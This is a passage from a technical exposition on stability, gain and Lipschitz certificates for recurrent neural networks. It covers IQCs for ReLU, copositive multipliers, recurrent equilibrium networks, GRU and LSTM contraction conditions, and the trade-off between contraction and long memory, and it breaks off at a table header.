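The missing information is that ReLU's outputs at two successive steps are both nonnegative, so w_t w_{t−1} ≥ 0. The unstable system violates this because its outputs alternate in sign. Since h_t = w_{t−1} and w_t(w_t − v_t) = 0,

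w_t² = w_t v_t = −2 w_t w_{t−1} + w_t x_t ≤ w_t x_t.

If w_t is positive, dividing by it gives w_t ≤ x_t, which proves the gain of 1.

To use such facts in a matrix inequality, the analyst adds a filter, a small linear system that stores the last N values of v and w. These values become part of the state, so the matrix P grows to include them, and the constraints can combine current values with stored ones.

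Megretski and Rantzer introduced the general framework in 1997 in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) requires a quadratic expression in the filtered signals to be nonnegative when summed over time. The word "integral" comes from the continuous-time version, which uses an integral instead of a sum.

Some of these sums are nonnegative at every stopping time, and engineers call such constraints hard. A soft constraint only guarantees that the total over infinitely many steps is nonnegative, provided the signals have finite size. For example, the terms 3, −5 and 4 have running totals of 3, −2 and 2. The final total is positive, but a proof that stopped after the second term would fail. The telescoping argument can stop at any T, so it requires a hard constraint.

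*Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the trade-off between the 1997 theorem and its own proof. The theorem accepts soft constraints and doesn't require V to be nonnegative, but it guarantees only a bounded response to inputs. The paper's proof requires a hard constraint and a nonnegative V, but it also shows that the state returns to zero.

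Hard constraints derived for a single ReLU were tested on a loop with two state variables and an adjustable feedback strength α. Without memory, the constraints certified stability up to α = 0.65. Lengthening the filter raised this limit to 1.46, then 170, then 221. General slope constraints with the same filters certified stability only up to 0.91. No filter could raise their limit beyond 1.087, because they also cover the identity function, which makes the loop unstable at that strength.

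In an earlier simulation, Vahedi Noori and colleagues ran the same loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, and the state returned to zero every time. A proof by hand shows that the loop is stable for every α ≥ 0, so even the limit of 221 is far too low. As in the neuron with −2h_t, past outputs always enter the loop with a negative sign, so feedback can only lower the input to the ReLU.

An older way to connect steps, called lifting, treats a block of steps as one large step. A ReLU that runs for six steps then counts as six neurons, and the constraints can include products of their outputs. For the network with two ReLUs, blocks of six steps lowered the gain bound from 7.56 to 3.13, and from 34.4 to 4.26 with general slope constraints. However, lifting never compares steps in different blocks, even adjacent ones, whereas a filter compares every step with the N before it.

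### Copositive multipliers

With many neurons, there are many pairs of signals to multiply, so the analyst needs a systematic way to weight the products. For ReLU, the vectors w − v and w have no negative entries. The analyst stacks them into one vector z and chooses a symmetric matrix Q of weights. The constraint z′Qz ≥ 0 is valid if Q is copositive, which means that z′Qz is nonnegative for every z without negative entries.

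Standard semidefinite programming uses the stricter requirement that z′Qz be nonnegative for all z. This excludes useful constraints. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives z′Qz = 2 z_1 z_2, which is negative for z = (1, −1). The matrix therefore isn't positive semidefinite, but it is copositive because two nonnegative numbers have a nonnegative product.

This approach grew out of a simpler stability test, which checks that the linear part of the loop has a gain below 1 and that the activation functions never enlarge a signal. If both hold, signals shrink each time round the loop. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2020), in *l_2 Induced Norm Analysis of Discrete-Time LTI Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals*, noticed that the linear part receives only nonnegative signals from ReLUs, so only its gain for such signals matters. In one example, a linear system's gain was 9.08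 for arbitrary inputs but between 5.95 and 6.90 for nonnegative ones.

Ebihara, Waki and colleagues then brought the idea into the IQC framework in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers* (2022), so that analysts could combine it with existing constraints. They varied two weights of a six-neuron network and tested which combinations they could prove stable. Adding copositive multipliers to the best earlier constraints enlarged the certified region. Even their simpler test for nonnegative signals proved stability at one combination where those earlier constraints could not.

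However, checking whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large matrices. Ebihara and colleagues therefore use only matrices that are the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. All such sums are copositive. Every copositive matrix up to 4 × 4, which is large enough for two ReLUs at one step, can be written as such a sum, but some larger ones cannot. More elaborate approximations come arbitrarily close to the full set of copositive matrices, but they make the resulting programs larger, and Ebihara and colleagues consider this growth prohibitive for realistic networks.

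Using the complete set of constraints takes even more computation. Each pattern of positive and negative inputs determines which ReLUs are active, and within a pattern the outputs are linear functions of the inputs. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that a quadratic constraint holds for n ReLUs exactly when it passes one copositivity test for each of the 2^n patterns. That means 16 tests for four ReLUs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 ReLUs. In an example with four ReLUs, the complete set proved stability up to a feedback strength of about 1.10, compared with 0.70 for the standard ReLU constraints.

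### A network with two ReLUs

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) gives the clearest comparison of these methods. It extends the hard constraints from one ReLU to many and computes gain bounds for a network with two ReLUs, four state variables and two disturbance inputs. The network's output is that of the first ReLU. In the table below, N is the number of past steps that the filter stores, and the corresponding blocks have N + 1 steps.

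| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General slope, blocks | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| General slope, filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, blocks | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

All of these are valid upper bounds for the same ReLU network, so they range from 14.22 to 1.136 only because some proofs give tighter bounds than others. The ReLU conditions alone reduce the bound from 14.22 to 4.017. General slope constraints with a memory of one past step help even more, giving a bound of 1.787.

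The general bound stops improving at 1.698 because it must also hold for the linear network obtained by replacing both ReLUs with the identity function, and that network has a gain of about 1.698. The identity function has a slope of 1, so it satisfies every general slope constraint, and no filter can bring the bound below the linear network's gain. Getting below that gain requires constraints that exclude the identity function.

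The true gain of the ReLU network is at least 1, because a positive disturbance to the first ReLU at a single step passes unchanged to the output, and the negative feedback then keeps later outputs at zero. The bound of 1.136 is therefore at most 14% too high. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also prove that a longer filter never worsens the best bound. With N = 3, the calculation took 1.3 seconds.

However, the network is tiny. With a three-step filter, the storage function covers the four original state variables and 12 remembered values, so P has 136 distinct entries. For a standard network with 64 hidden neurons and the same filter, the storage function would cover 448 values and P would have about 100,000 distinct entries. There would also be tens of thousands of multipliers. The largest recurrent network in any of these experiments had six neurons. In 2024, Vahedi Noori and colleagues left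 the question of how much computation larger networks would need to future work, and the 2026 results don't address it.

### What a gain implies about one output

A gain bound limits the size of the whole output signal, but it can be a weak limit on any particular output. Suppose the network with gain bound 1.136 starts at zero and receives a disturbance of size 0.01 at every step. After T steps the input signal has size 0.01√T, so the output signal has size at most 0.01136√T. The bound doesn't determine how the output is spread over the steps. With T = 10,000, it allows the network to output almost nothing for 9,999 steps and then produce an output of size close to 1.136 at the last step.

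| Steps | Limit on any single output | Limit on the root-mean-square output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1.14 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.4 | 0.011 |

The last column is the square root of the average squared output. Its limit is the same at every horizon, so the gain is useful when the average matters, as with a controller's energy use or typical tracking error. When a single large output could cause damage, the relevant limit is the one in the middle column, which soon becomes useless as the horizon grows.

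This growth comes from the way the gain measures signals. The bound on the network's actual output does not grow with the horizon. Past outputs enter with a negative sign in all four connections between the ReLUs except the one from the second ReLU to the first. Both connections into the second ReLU are therefore negative, so its output never exceeds its own disturbance, which is at most 0.01. Its past outputs reach the first ReLU with weights 0.21, 0.21 × 0.92, 0.21 × 0.92² and so on, which sum to 2.625. The output of the network is therefore at most 0.01 + 2.625 × 0.01 ≈ 0.036 at every step. At step 10,000, the bound from the gain is about 30 times as large.

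### A bound on the peak that does not grow

The storage function can also bound the peak if old energy fades. Instead of adding up all past inputs equally, we require that for some ρ below 1 and some constant c

V(h_{t+1}) ≤ ρ V(h_t) + c |x_t|².

Each step keeps at most a fraction ρ of the stored energy and adds at most c times the energy of the new input. If the network starts at zero and every input has size at most δ, then

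V(h_t) ≤ c δ² (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = c δ² / (1 − ρ).

The right side doesn't depend on t, so the same bound on V holds at every step. The set of states that satisfy this bound is invariant for inputs of that size.

For the neuron with a = 0.5, choose V(h) = h² again. The constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0 implies |w| ≤ |v|, so

h_{t+1}² ≤ (0.5 h_t + x_t)² ≤ 0.5 h_t² + 2 x_t².

The second inequality holds because (p + q)² is never more than 2p² + 2q². This gives ρ = 0.5 and c = 2. With δ = 0.01, the limit on h² is 2 × 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0004, so the state stays within 0.02 at every step. This matches the earlier direct calculation for this neuron.

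For larger networks, the new requirement leads to another matrix inequality. When ρ is fixed, finding P and the multipliers is again a semidefinite program, which the analyst can solve for several values of ρ.

A gain certificate with some slack already contains a bound of this kind. If all the eigenvalues of L are negative, the one-step inequality still holds with an extra term ε|h_t|² on the left, for some small positive ε. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of P, so that V(h_t) ≤ λ|h_t|². Then

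V(h_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ε/λ) V(h_t) + γ² |x_t|²,

which is the decay condition with ρ = 1 − ε/λ and c = γ². The one-step inequality also gives |y_t|² ≤ V(h_t) + γ²|x_t|², so a limit on V yields a limit on every output.

This argument requires the constraints to hold at each step, because it gives recent steps more weight than old ones. The ReLU constraints with a filter do, since each is either a product of two nonnegative numbers or exactly zero. The argument therefore applies to the certificate with gain 1.136. General slope constraints that connect different steps may hold only when summed with equal weights, so they would need a separate proof for the weighted sum.

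Slow decay makes the peak bound weaker. In the two-ReLU network, one state variable shrinks by only 2% per step when both ReLUs are inactive. Because V is quadratic, it can then shrink by at most about 4% per step, so ρ can't be below 0.96. With γ = 1.136 and disturbances of 0.01, the peak bound from this certificate is at least 0.058, compared with 0.036 from the signs of the connections. ρ may be much closer to 1, which would make the bound larger, but the bound would still be the same at step 100 and step 1,000,000.

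## How far two runs can drift apart

The bounds on gain and peak output apply to one run of a network at a time. To find out how much sensor noise can change an output, an engineer has to compare a run with the noise to one without it. The bounds aren't enough for this, because two runs can both stay within them and still end up far apart.

Two runs of the neuron h_{t+1} = ReLU(−2h_t + x_t) can drift apart even though its gain is 1 and its output never exceeds its latest positive input. Suppose every input is 1. A run that starts at exactly 1/3 stays there, because −2/3 + 1 = 1/3. A run that starts at 0.334 moves to 0.332, then 0.336, then 0.328. Its distance from 1/3 doubles at each step until the ninth, when the run starts alternating between 0 and 1. Both runs satisfy the gain bound, but the difference between them grows from less than 0.001 to as much as 2/3.

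A small change in one input has the same effect. For example, both runs could start at zero, with a first input of 1/3 in one run and 0.334 in the other, and every later input equal to 1. The outputs would then differ forever, even though only the first inputs differ.

Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that the states of an ordinary recurrent network with sigmoid activations always stay within a fixed range, but the network can still be chaotic within that range, so that nearby runs separate rapidly. This can't happen in a linear system whose state decays to zero without input, because the difference between two runs with the same inputs obeys the same equation as one run without input. In a nonlinear network, how the difference evolves depends on the states of the two runs.

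### Three ways to compare two runs

Let Δh_t, Δx_t and Δy_t be the differences between two runs in their states, inputs and outputs at step t. Three properties limit these differences over every horizon:

- **Contraction:** if the inputs are the same, |Δh_t| ≤ K α^t |Δh_0| for some α below 1. The constants K and α must work for all input sequences and starting states. A K above 1 allows the difference to grow for a while before it fades.
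- **Incremental input-to-state stability:** |Δh_t| ≤ β(|Δh_0|, t) + η(largest |Δx_s| so far). The function β falls to zero as t grows, and η falls to zero as the input difference does.
- **Incremental ℓ2 gain:** if the starting states are the same, Σ_t |Δy_t|² ≤ γ² Σ_t |Δx_t|². The smallest such γ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from whole input sequences to whole output sequences.

Contraction implies the other two if one step can move the state by at most L times the change in its input. For a standard tanh or ReLU network, L is the largest factor by which the matrix W_x can stretch a vector. To see why, turn one input sequence into the other by changing one input at a time. Changing x_s moves the next state by at most L|Δx_s|. After that the inputs agree again, so contraction shrinks the difference. Adding up the changes gives

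|Δh_t| ≤ K α^t |Δh_0| + K L (|Δx_{t−1}| + α |Δx_{t−2}| + α² |Δx_{t−3}| + …).

If no input changes by more than ε, the second term is at most K L ε / (1 − α) at every step, which proves incremental input-to-state stability. The same inequality limits the incremental gain from inputs to hidden states to K L / (1 − α). A linear output layer multiplies this bound by its stretch factor.

The reverse implications don't hold. The neuron h_{t+1} = tanh(h_t + x_t), with a = 1, is incrementally input-to-state stable, but differences between two runs fade too slowly for it to be contracting. Without input, a state that starts at 0.957 is still about 0.039 after 1,000 steps. This neuron also has no finite incremental gain, because it sums very small inputs almost exactly. A finite incremental gain doesn't imply contraction, since the output may ignore part of the state. If a network contains the neuron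 with a = 2 but never uses it in the output, the bit stored in that neuron doesn't affect the gain.

Bonassi and colleagues note that incremental input-to-state stability implies the ordinary kind. The proof compares any run with one that stays at zero, so zero must be a resting state. The same comparison turns an incremental gain into an ordinary gain. The ReLU neuron above has an ordinary gain of 1 but no finite incremental gain, so an ordinary gain doesn't imply an incremental one either.

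### The limit for one neuron

For h_{t+1} = tanh(a h_t + x_t) with a between 0 and 1, the constants are simple. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if the inputs differ by at most ε,

|Δh_{t+1}| ≤ a |Δh_t| + ε.

Two runs from the same start therefore differ by at most ε after one step, ε(1 + a) after two and ε(1 + a + a²) after three. These sums never exceed ε/(1 − a), however many steps the network takes. The table gives this limit for ε = 0.01, next to the largest difference two runs can actually approach.

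| a | Limit ε/(1 − a) | Largest actual difference | Steps until an old difference is below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.41 | 459 |

At a = 0.99 the limit is half the neuron's whole range and more than twice the true value. The calculation assumes that tanh has a slope of 1 everywhere, but the slope is 1 only at zero, and two runs 0.41 apart can't both be at zero. A finite horizon gives a tighter bound here, since the sum is only 0.18 after 20 steps.

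For a layer of neurons, the largest stretch factor of W_h takes the place of a. If it is below 1, the network is contracting. This test is easy to apply but rejects many networks in which differences between runs fade. One example is the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), which Manchester and colleagues use for another purpose. It doubles the length of the vector (0, 1), so it fails the test, but every difference halves at each step from the second onward.

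Weighting the coordinates differently solves this problem. If V = Δh_1² + 16 Δh_2², this matrix at least halves V at every step. Applying tanh preserves this bound because it never enlarges the difference in any coordinate. The drawback is that K = 4, because a difference in the second coordinate contributes four times as much to √V as an equal difference in the first.

Finding suitable weights is harder while the network is still learning. In Manchester and colleagues' example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) is stable, and so is its mirror image, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). But their average, with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 0.25), makes some differences grow by 25% per step. The stable matrices therefore don't form a convex set, and training that moves in a straight line between two stable networks can pass through unstable ones.

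### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, avoid this difficulty with a design in which every choice of trainable numbers produces a contracting network. A recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, is the loop of linear system and activation functions from the previous section, with a bias added to each linear equation:

h_{t+1} = A h_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 x_t + b_h

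v_t = C_1 h_t + D_11 w_t + D_12 x_t + b_v

As before, w_t = φ(v_t), and the output y_t is a similar combination of h_t, w_t and x_t. The biases cancel when we subtract one run from another.

The term D_11 w_t lets neurons use each other's outputs within a single step. If D_11 has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, and the computer can evaluate them in order. Deep feedforward networks are special cases of this. With a full D_11, w_t appears on both sides of the equation that defines it, so the computer has to solve for an equilibrium at every step, which gives the design its name.

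Write |Δh|_P² for Δh′PΔh, where P is a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues. The network is contracting if there are a P and positive multipliers λ_i such that

|A Δh + B_1 Δw|_P² − |Δh|_P² + 2 Σ_i λ_i Δw_i (Δv_i − Δw_i) < 0

whenever Δh and Δw are not both zero, where Δv = C_1 Δh + D_11 Δw. The slope constraint keeps the last sum at or above zero in any real pair of runs, so |Δh|_P² shrinks at every step. With Λ as the diagonal matrix of the λ_i, the condition says that the matrix with block rows

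(P − A′PA, −C_1′Λ − A′PB_1)

(−ΛC_1 − B_1′PA, 2Λ − ΛD_11 − D_11′Λ − B_1′PB_1)

has only positive eigenvalues. For the tanh neuron, P = 1 and λ = 1 give the matrix with rows (1, −a) and (−a, 1), which passes exactly when a lies between −1 and 1.

The stronger ReLU constraints from the previous section don't help with this inequality because, as Revay and colleagues explain, they fail for differences between runs. For example, the product of two ReLU outputs is never negative, but the product of their changes between two runs can be, because one output can rise while the other falls. This isn't a weakness of the method for the neuron with −2h_t, because its runs do separate.

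A certified gain requires a similar inequality that also contains Δx and Δy. Summing it over time gives

Σ_t |Δy_t|² ≤ γ² Σ_t |Δx_t|² + γ |Δh_0|_P².

The last term accounts for the two runs starting in different states. Revay and colleagues also prove that every REN that meets their contraction condition has a finite incremental gain, though it may be large.

### Reading safe weights off a free matrix

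During training, P, Λ and the weights are all unknown, and the condition multiplies them together. Revay and colleagues change variables so that the condition becomes a requirement that all eigenvalues of a single symmetric matrix H are positive. They then set H = X′X + εI, where X is any square matrix, ε is a tiny positive number and I is the identity matrix. This H always meets the requirement, and they compute the weights from its blocks.

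With one state and one neuron, X has three rows and three columns, and the rules are

E = (H_11 + H_33)/2, A = H_31/E, B_1 = H_32/E, C_1 = −2H_21/H_22.

Suppose X has the rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). If we ignore the tiny ε, H has the rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). This gives E = 1.5, A = 0, B_1 = 2/3 and C_1 = 1. Without inputs or biases, the network is

h_{t+1} = (2/3) tanh(h_t),

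so old differences shrink by at least a third at every step. Now change the −1 in the first row of X to −10. One might expect stronger feedback, but H_22 rises to 101 and C_1 falls to about 0.2. Extreme values in X can't break the guarantee.

The input and output weights don't affect contraction, so training can set them freely. To impose a gain limit γ, Revay and colleagues add terms to H that account for these weights. In both cases, ordinary gradient descent can adjust all the free numbers, and the network satisfies the guarantee after every update.

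### The cost in accuracy

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter on the ground. A shaker on one wing vibrated the aircraft, and three sensors recorded the accelerations. Each of the seven recordings had 73,728 samples, and the networks trained on four of them in sequences of 1,024 steps. The RENs had 75 state variables, 150 neurons and about 118,000 parameters, roughly as many parameters as the LSTM and the ordinary recurrent network they were compared with.

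The table gives results for RENs whose neurons can be evaluated in order. The second row is the largest amplification that a gradient search found, and the error is the size of the prediction error relative to that of the true signal.

| Guaranteed limit on the gain | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | None set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest amplification found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
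| Test error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

Contraction alone did not reduce accuracy on this task, since the RENs with loose limits predicted slightly better than the LSTM. A tight limit did reduce accuracy, and the error nearly doubled between no set limit and a limit of 10. The data suit a contracting model because a vibrating airframe settles down when the shaker stops, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks where old inputs should keep their influence.

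The guarantees were fairly tight where they mattered most. At a limit of 10, the search found an amplification of 8.8, so the true gain is between 8.8 and 10. At a limit of 100, it is between 60.6 and 100. RENs typically had about a tenth of the ordinary recurrent network's sensitivity on the F-16 data, and about a hundredth on a second benchmark, an electronic circuit with heavy noise.

A gain only weakly limits how much any single output can change. With noise of 0.01 at each of 73,728 steps, a gain of 10 allows one output to change by 27, even though Revay and colleagues scaled the data to a standard deviation of 1. A useful limit on the largest change has to come from the contraction rate, as in the calculation with ε/(1 − a).

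They use such a calculation for an observer, a network that estimates the hidden state of a physical system from measurements. Suppose the observer contracts at rate α in the measure P, and its one-step prediction from the true state is never off by more than ρ. If there is no measurement noise, its error eventually stays below

2ρ/(1 − α) × √(largest eigenvalue of P / smallest eigenvalue of P).

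In a simulated reaction-diffusion process with 51 state variables, the observer started from a wrong estimate and converged quickly to the true state, while a plain simulation from the same wrong start did not. However, the training data can't prove the value of ρ, because the one-step limit has to hold at every state, not only at the sampled ones.

### Faster and smaller versions

RENs are slow because they require an equilibrium calculation at every step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes this calculation by setting D_11 to zero and replacing the layer of activation functions with a deep feedforward network. This inner network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the linear part has a gain from w to v below 1, so a difference between two runs gets smaller each time it goes round the loop. Existing feedforward designs that meet the Lipschitz bound, including convolutional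 ones, can serve as the inner network.

A product of two separate gains can be a crude test, but Barbara and colleagues argue that this matters less here because training adjusts both parts together, so the learned weights can include any rescaling that would make the test less strict. They report training and inference up to ten times faster than for RENs, with similar accuracy on tasks in modelling, state estimation, control and image classification. For networks with a set gain limit, their construction omits the direct connection D_22 from input to output, which makes these networks slightly less flexible.

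Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, starts from a finished REN and reduces its number of state variables. The method confines the state to a smaller space, given by the columns of a matrix V. After each step it projects the new state back into that space with the matrix

W′ = (V′PV)⁻¹V′P.

This is a perpendicular projection if we measure length with P, so it never lengthens a difference. The contraction rate and the gain limit therefore carry over to the small network for any V. An iterative search then looks for a V that keeps the linear part accurate.

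Shakib's example uses a randomly generated REN with 100 state variables, 100 neurons and a gain limit of 2. After reduction to 10 state variables, the error was less than a tenth the size of the output in the plotted test on random noise. The reduced network kept all 100 neurons, so the saving was only partial. Shakib gives no bound on the output error. The theorem guarantees that the network stays stable even if only one state variable remains, but by then it may no longer be a good copy of the original.

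### Conditions for LSTMs and GRUs

Bonassi and colleagues report that inequalities on the weights can also guarantee incremental input-to-state stability for LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have fewer gates. Such inequalities follow from the update equations. For a GRU, they are

h_{t+1} = z ∘ h_t + (1 − z) ∘ tanh(W_r x_t + U_r (f ∘ h_t) + b_r),

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and the gates z and f are sigmoids of the current input and state, with recurrent weights U_z and U_f. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a tanh, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there.

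Take two runs with the same inputs, and let d be the largest difference in any coordinate. The difference at the next step has three sources:

- The old state passes through with weight z.
- The new content differs by at most q d and enters with weight 1 − z. Here q = ‖U_r‖(f̄ + ¼‖U_f‖), where f̄ is the largest value that the gate f can take and ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row.
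- The gate z differs by at most ¼‖U_z‖ d, because the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds ¼. It mixes two values that are at most 2 apart.

The new difference is therefore at most (z + (1 − z)q + ½‖U_z‖) d. If z̄ is the largest value of z, every difference shrinks when

q + ‖U_z‖ / (2(1 − z̄)) < 1.

With q = 0.45, ‖U_z‖ = 0.2 and z̄ = 0.7, the left side is 0.78, and differences shrink by at least 6.5% per step. If z̄ is 0.9 instead, the left side is 1.45 and the test fails.

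An LSTM needs a limit on its cell state as well. Let f̄, ī and ō be the largest values of the gates on the old cell state, the new content and the output, and let U_f, U_i, U_o and U_c be the recurrent weights of the three gates and the content. A cell state that starts within c̄ = ī/(1 − f̄) stays there. A difference of d in h then changes the next cell state by at most s d, where

s = ī‖U_c‖ + ¼‖U_i‖ + ¼c̄‖U_f‖.

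If we follow the differences in both vectors, they shrink exponentially when ‖U_o‖ is below 4 and

ō s < (1 − f̄)(1 − ¼‖U_o‖).

With one unit, all recurrent weights equal to 0.1 and ī = ō = 0.6, the left side is 0.096 and the right side is 0.195 at f̄ = 0.8, so the test succeeds. At f̄ = 0.9, the left side is 0.141 and the right side is 0.098, so the test fails even though the recurrent weights are still small. Raising f̄ makes the test harder to pass because it increases c̄ on the left side and lowers the right side.

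These tests cover every horizon, but only for inputs in a known range, because the largest gate values depend on the inputs. A stable network can also fail them. Bonassi and colleagues recommend adding a penalty to the training objective that rises steeply when the network violates an inequality, and training until the inequality holds. They warn that this makes sense only if the real system is stable too. If it isn't, the penalty may make the network a poor model of the system.

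### Certifying a trained network

For a network that already exists, Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute a Lipschitz bound for a fixed number of steps with a method called RNN-SDP. It unrolls the network to N steps and applies the slope constraint to every neuron at every step. A semidefinite program then finds the smallest L that these constraints can prove in

|Δy_N|² ≤ L² (|Δh_0|² + |Δx_1|² + … + |Δx_N|²).

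Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 tanh networks on a simulated system of three water tanks, using 1,000 sequences of 100 steps. The training objective penalized the largest stretch factor of W_h when it exceeded 1, and training ended only once the factor was below 1. For each length from 1 to 100 steps, they compared the certified bound with the largest amplification a gradient search found. The gaps reported earlier, about 1% on short sequences and 30% on long ones, come from this comparison.

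Both the bound and the search result fell as the sequences grew longer, then levelled off at around 10 steps. The starting state has its full effect on the first output, and that effect gradually fades. In the worst cases the search found at 100 steps, the two input sequences differed only near the end.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tried 10 million random pairs of inputs, but the largest amplification they found was always below the search result, by a margin that grew with sequence length. One reason is that random noise is spread evenly over all steps. At 100 steps, on average only a tenth of its squared size falls in the last 10 steps, where it can still change the output much. The rest adds to the measured size of the disturbance but has little effect on the output.

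The stability penalty already gave these networks a guarantee for every horizon. If W_h stretches vectors by a factor of at most ρ and W_x by at most L_x, changing the inputs moves the last hidden state by at most L_x/√(1 − ρ²) times the total change. For the neuron with a = 0.5, this is the earlier factor of 1.155. The semidefinite program may give a much tighter value, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer didn't compare the two. They also didn't test networks without the penalty, where the bound might loosen faster.

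The program also grows with the horizon. With n hidden neurons and m inputs per step, its main matrix over N steps has mN + n(N + 1) rows. For 64 neurons and three inputs, that is 734 rows at 10 steps and 6,764 at 100. Each program covers only the output at its last step, so bounding every output up to step 100 requires 100 programs. Restricting the inputs to their normal range between −1 and 1 tightened the bounds by only 1.1% on average.

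A Lipschitz bound for the whole sequence also holds for each output, though it may be looser than a bound computed for that output alone. Hamelbeck and Schiffer chose to bound single outputs because they worried that the gain for the whole sequence could be small even when an early output is sensitive. In their example, input changes of 4 and 3 produce output changes of 5 and 0, so the ratio is 1 for the whole sequence but 1.25 for the first step. However, a Lipschitz constant covers every possible pair of sequences, including the pair with the same first input change and no change in the second input. The whole-sequence ratio for that pair is at least 1.25.

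They also write that RENs don't account for errors in the starting state. The gain doesn't, but the inequality behind it does through the term γ|Δh_0|_P², and contraction makes the effect of these errors fade exponentially. RNN-SDP adds a single number that covers both kinds of error at a chosen step.

### Certifying afterwards or building the guarantee in

Certifying a finished network leaves its weights and accuracy unchanged, and it is the only option when retraining is impossible. But it can fail, because the semidefinite program for all horizons may have no solution, and a bound for a finite horizon may be too large to use. Anyone who changes the weights also has to repeat the certification.

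Training a REN produces both the guarantee and the matrix P that proves it. The guarantee holds over an unlimited horizon and needs no verification run. Networks can also be larger, because gradient descent never has to solve a semidefinite program. But the designer has to accept an unusual architecture and choose the gain limit before knowing how much it will reduce accuracy. The penalty method for LSTMs and GRUs keeps the familiar architecture, but training may end without satisfying the inequality.

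The published figures don't show which approach gives tighter bounds, because they come from different tests. The 30% gap for RNN-SDP is for the last output of networks that model water tanks, and it includes errors in the starting state. The gap of about 14% for the REN with a limit of 10 is for whole output sequences on aircraft data, with both runs starting from the same state. A fair test would apply RNN-SDP and the REN inequality to the same trained networks.

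Neither approach can give the neuron that stores a bit a useful bound of this kind over long horizons.

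## Why long memory limits these guarantees

The neuron that stores a bit is one case of a general conflict between memory and contraction. The argument for the conflict has three premises:

- Some tasks require an early input to change the output after any delay. For example, a network may have to report at the end of a sequence whether the first symbol was a 0 or a 1.
- If a network contracts for all inputs and all starting states, the effect of every early input on its state decays exponentially.
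- The outputs for the two answers must differ by a fixed margin, because otherwise noise or rounding could turn one into the other.

A globally contracting network fails a task that requires it to remember the first input once the delay is long enough. Suppose two input sequences differ by D in the first input and agree afterwards. By the inequality in the previous section, the states after t steps differ by at most K L D α^{t−1}. If the output layer multiplies differences by at most S and the outputs for the two correct answers must differ by at least m, the network cannot give both answers once K L S D α^{t−1} is below m.

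If an effect of size 1 is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, it falls below 0.1 after 22 steps. Scaling up the output by 1,000 extends the memory by only about 66 steps and amplifies the effect of noise by the same factor.

The argument requires the margin. The linear neuron h_{t+1} = 0.9 h_t + x_t is contracting, but if it starts at +1 or −1 and then receives only zeros, exact arithmetic preserves the sign forever. With noise of 0.01 at every step, the sign can first flip at step 23, when the stored value has shrunk to 0.089 and the accumulated noise can reach 0.091.

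A rate α closer to 1 lengthens the memory but loosens the bound. An effect of size 1 stays above 0.1 for 229 steps when α is 0.99, and for 2,301 steps when α is 0.999. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 also makes the limit on the effect of noise, ε/(1 − α), ten times as large, where ε is the noise per step. If an effect of size 1 must still be 0.1 after n steps, and noise may move each run by at most 0.05, then ε must stay below about 0.115/n. For n = 1,000, that is roughly 0.0001.

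Incremental input-to-state stability doesn't require an exponential rate, but it still conflicts with long memory because it also makes old differences vanish, though more slowly in some networks. This argument assumes that both runs receive the same later inputs, which need not hold for a language model that reads its own earlier output. Such a model can write a fact down and read it again later, even if it is contracting.

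### Tasks that need only recent inputs

Many tasks may not need long memory at all. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, make the best-known case for this view. They call a network stable if, for some λ below 1, every step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most λ, which is contraction with K = 1. They prove that such a network can ignore everything except its last k inputs and still end within ε of the same state, provided that

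k ≥ log(L B / ((1 − λ) ε)) / log(1/λ),

where B is the largest size of an input and L is the factor by which one step can stretch a change in its input. With L B = 1 and ε = 0.01, 66 inputs are enough at λ = 0.9, and 917 at λ = 0.99.

The forgetting that limits a contracting network's memory also makes the network easy to certify. At λ = 0.9, a verifier can cover an unlimited horizon by bounding the states after runs of up to 66 steps from zero and enlarging the result by 0.01.

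Miller and Hardt then tested how much contraction reduces accuracy. They trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs with one recurrent layer on four tasks: predicting the next notes in Bach chorales, labelling the words of airline queries, predicting the next word of a text, and predicting the next character of a text. They retrained the best models with a stability condition enforced after every update, without retuning the other settings. Lower scores are better on every task except the airline queries, where higher scores are better.

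| Task and measure | Ordinary, free | Ordinary, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
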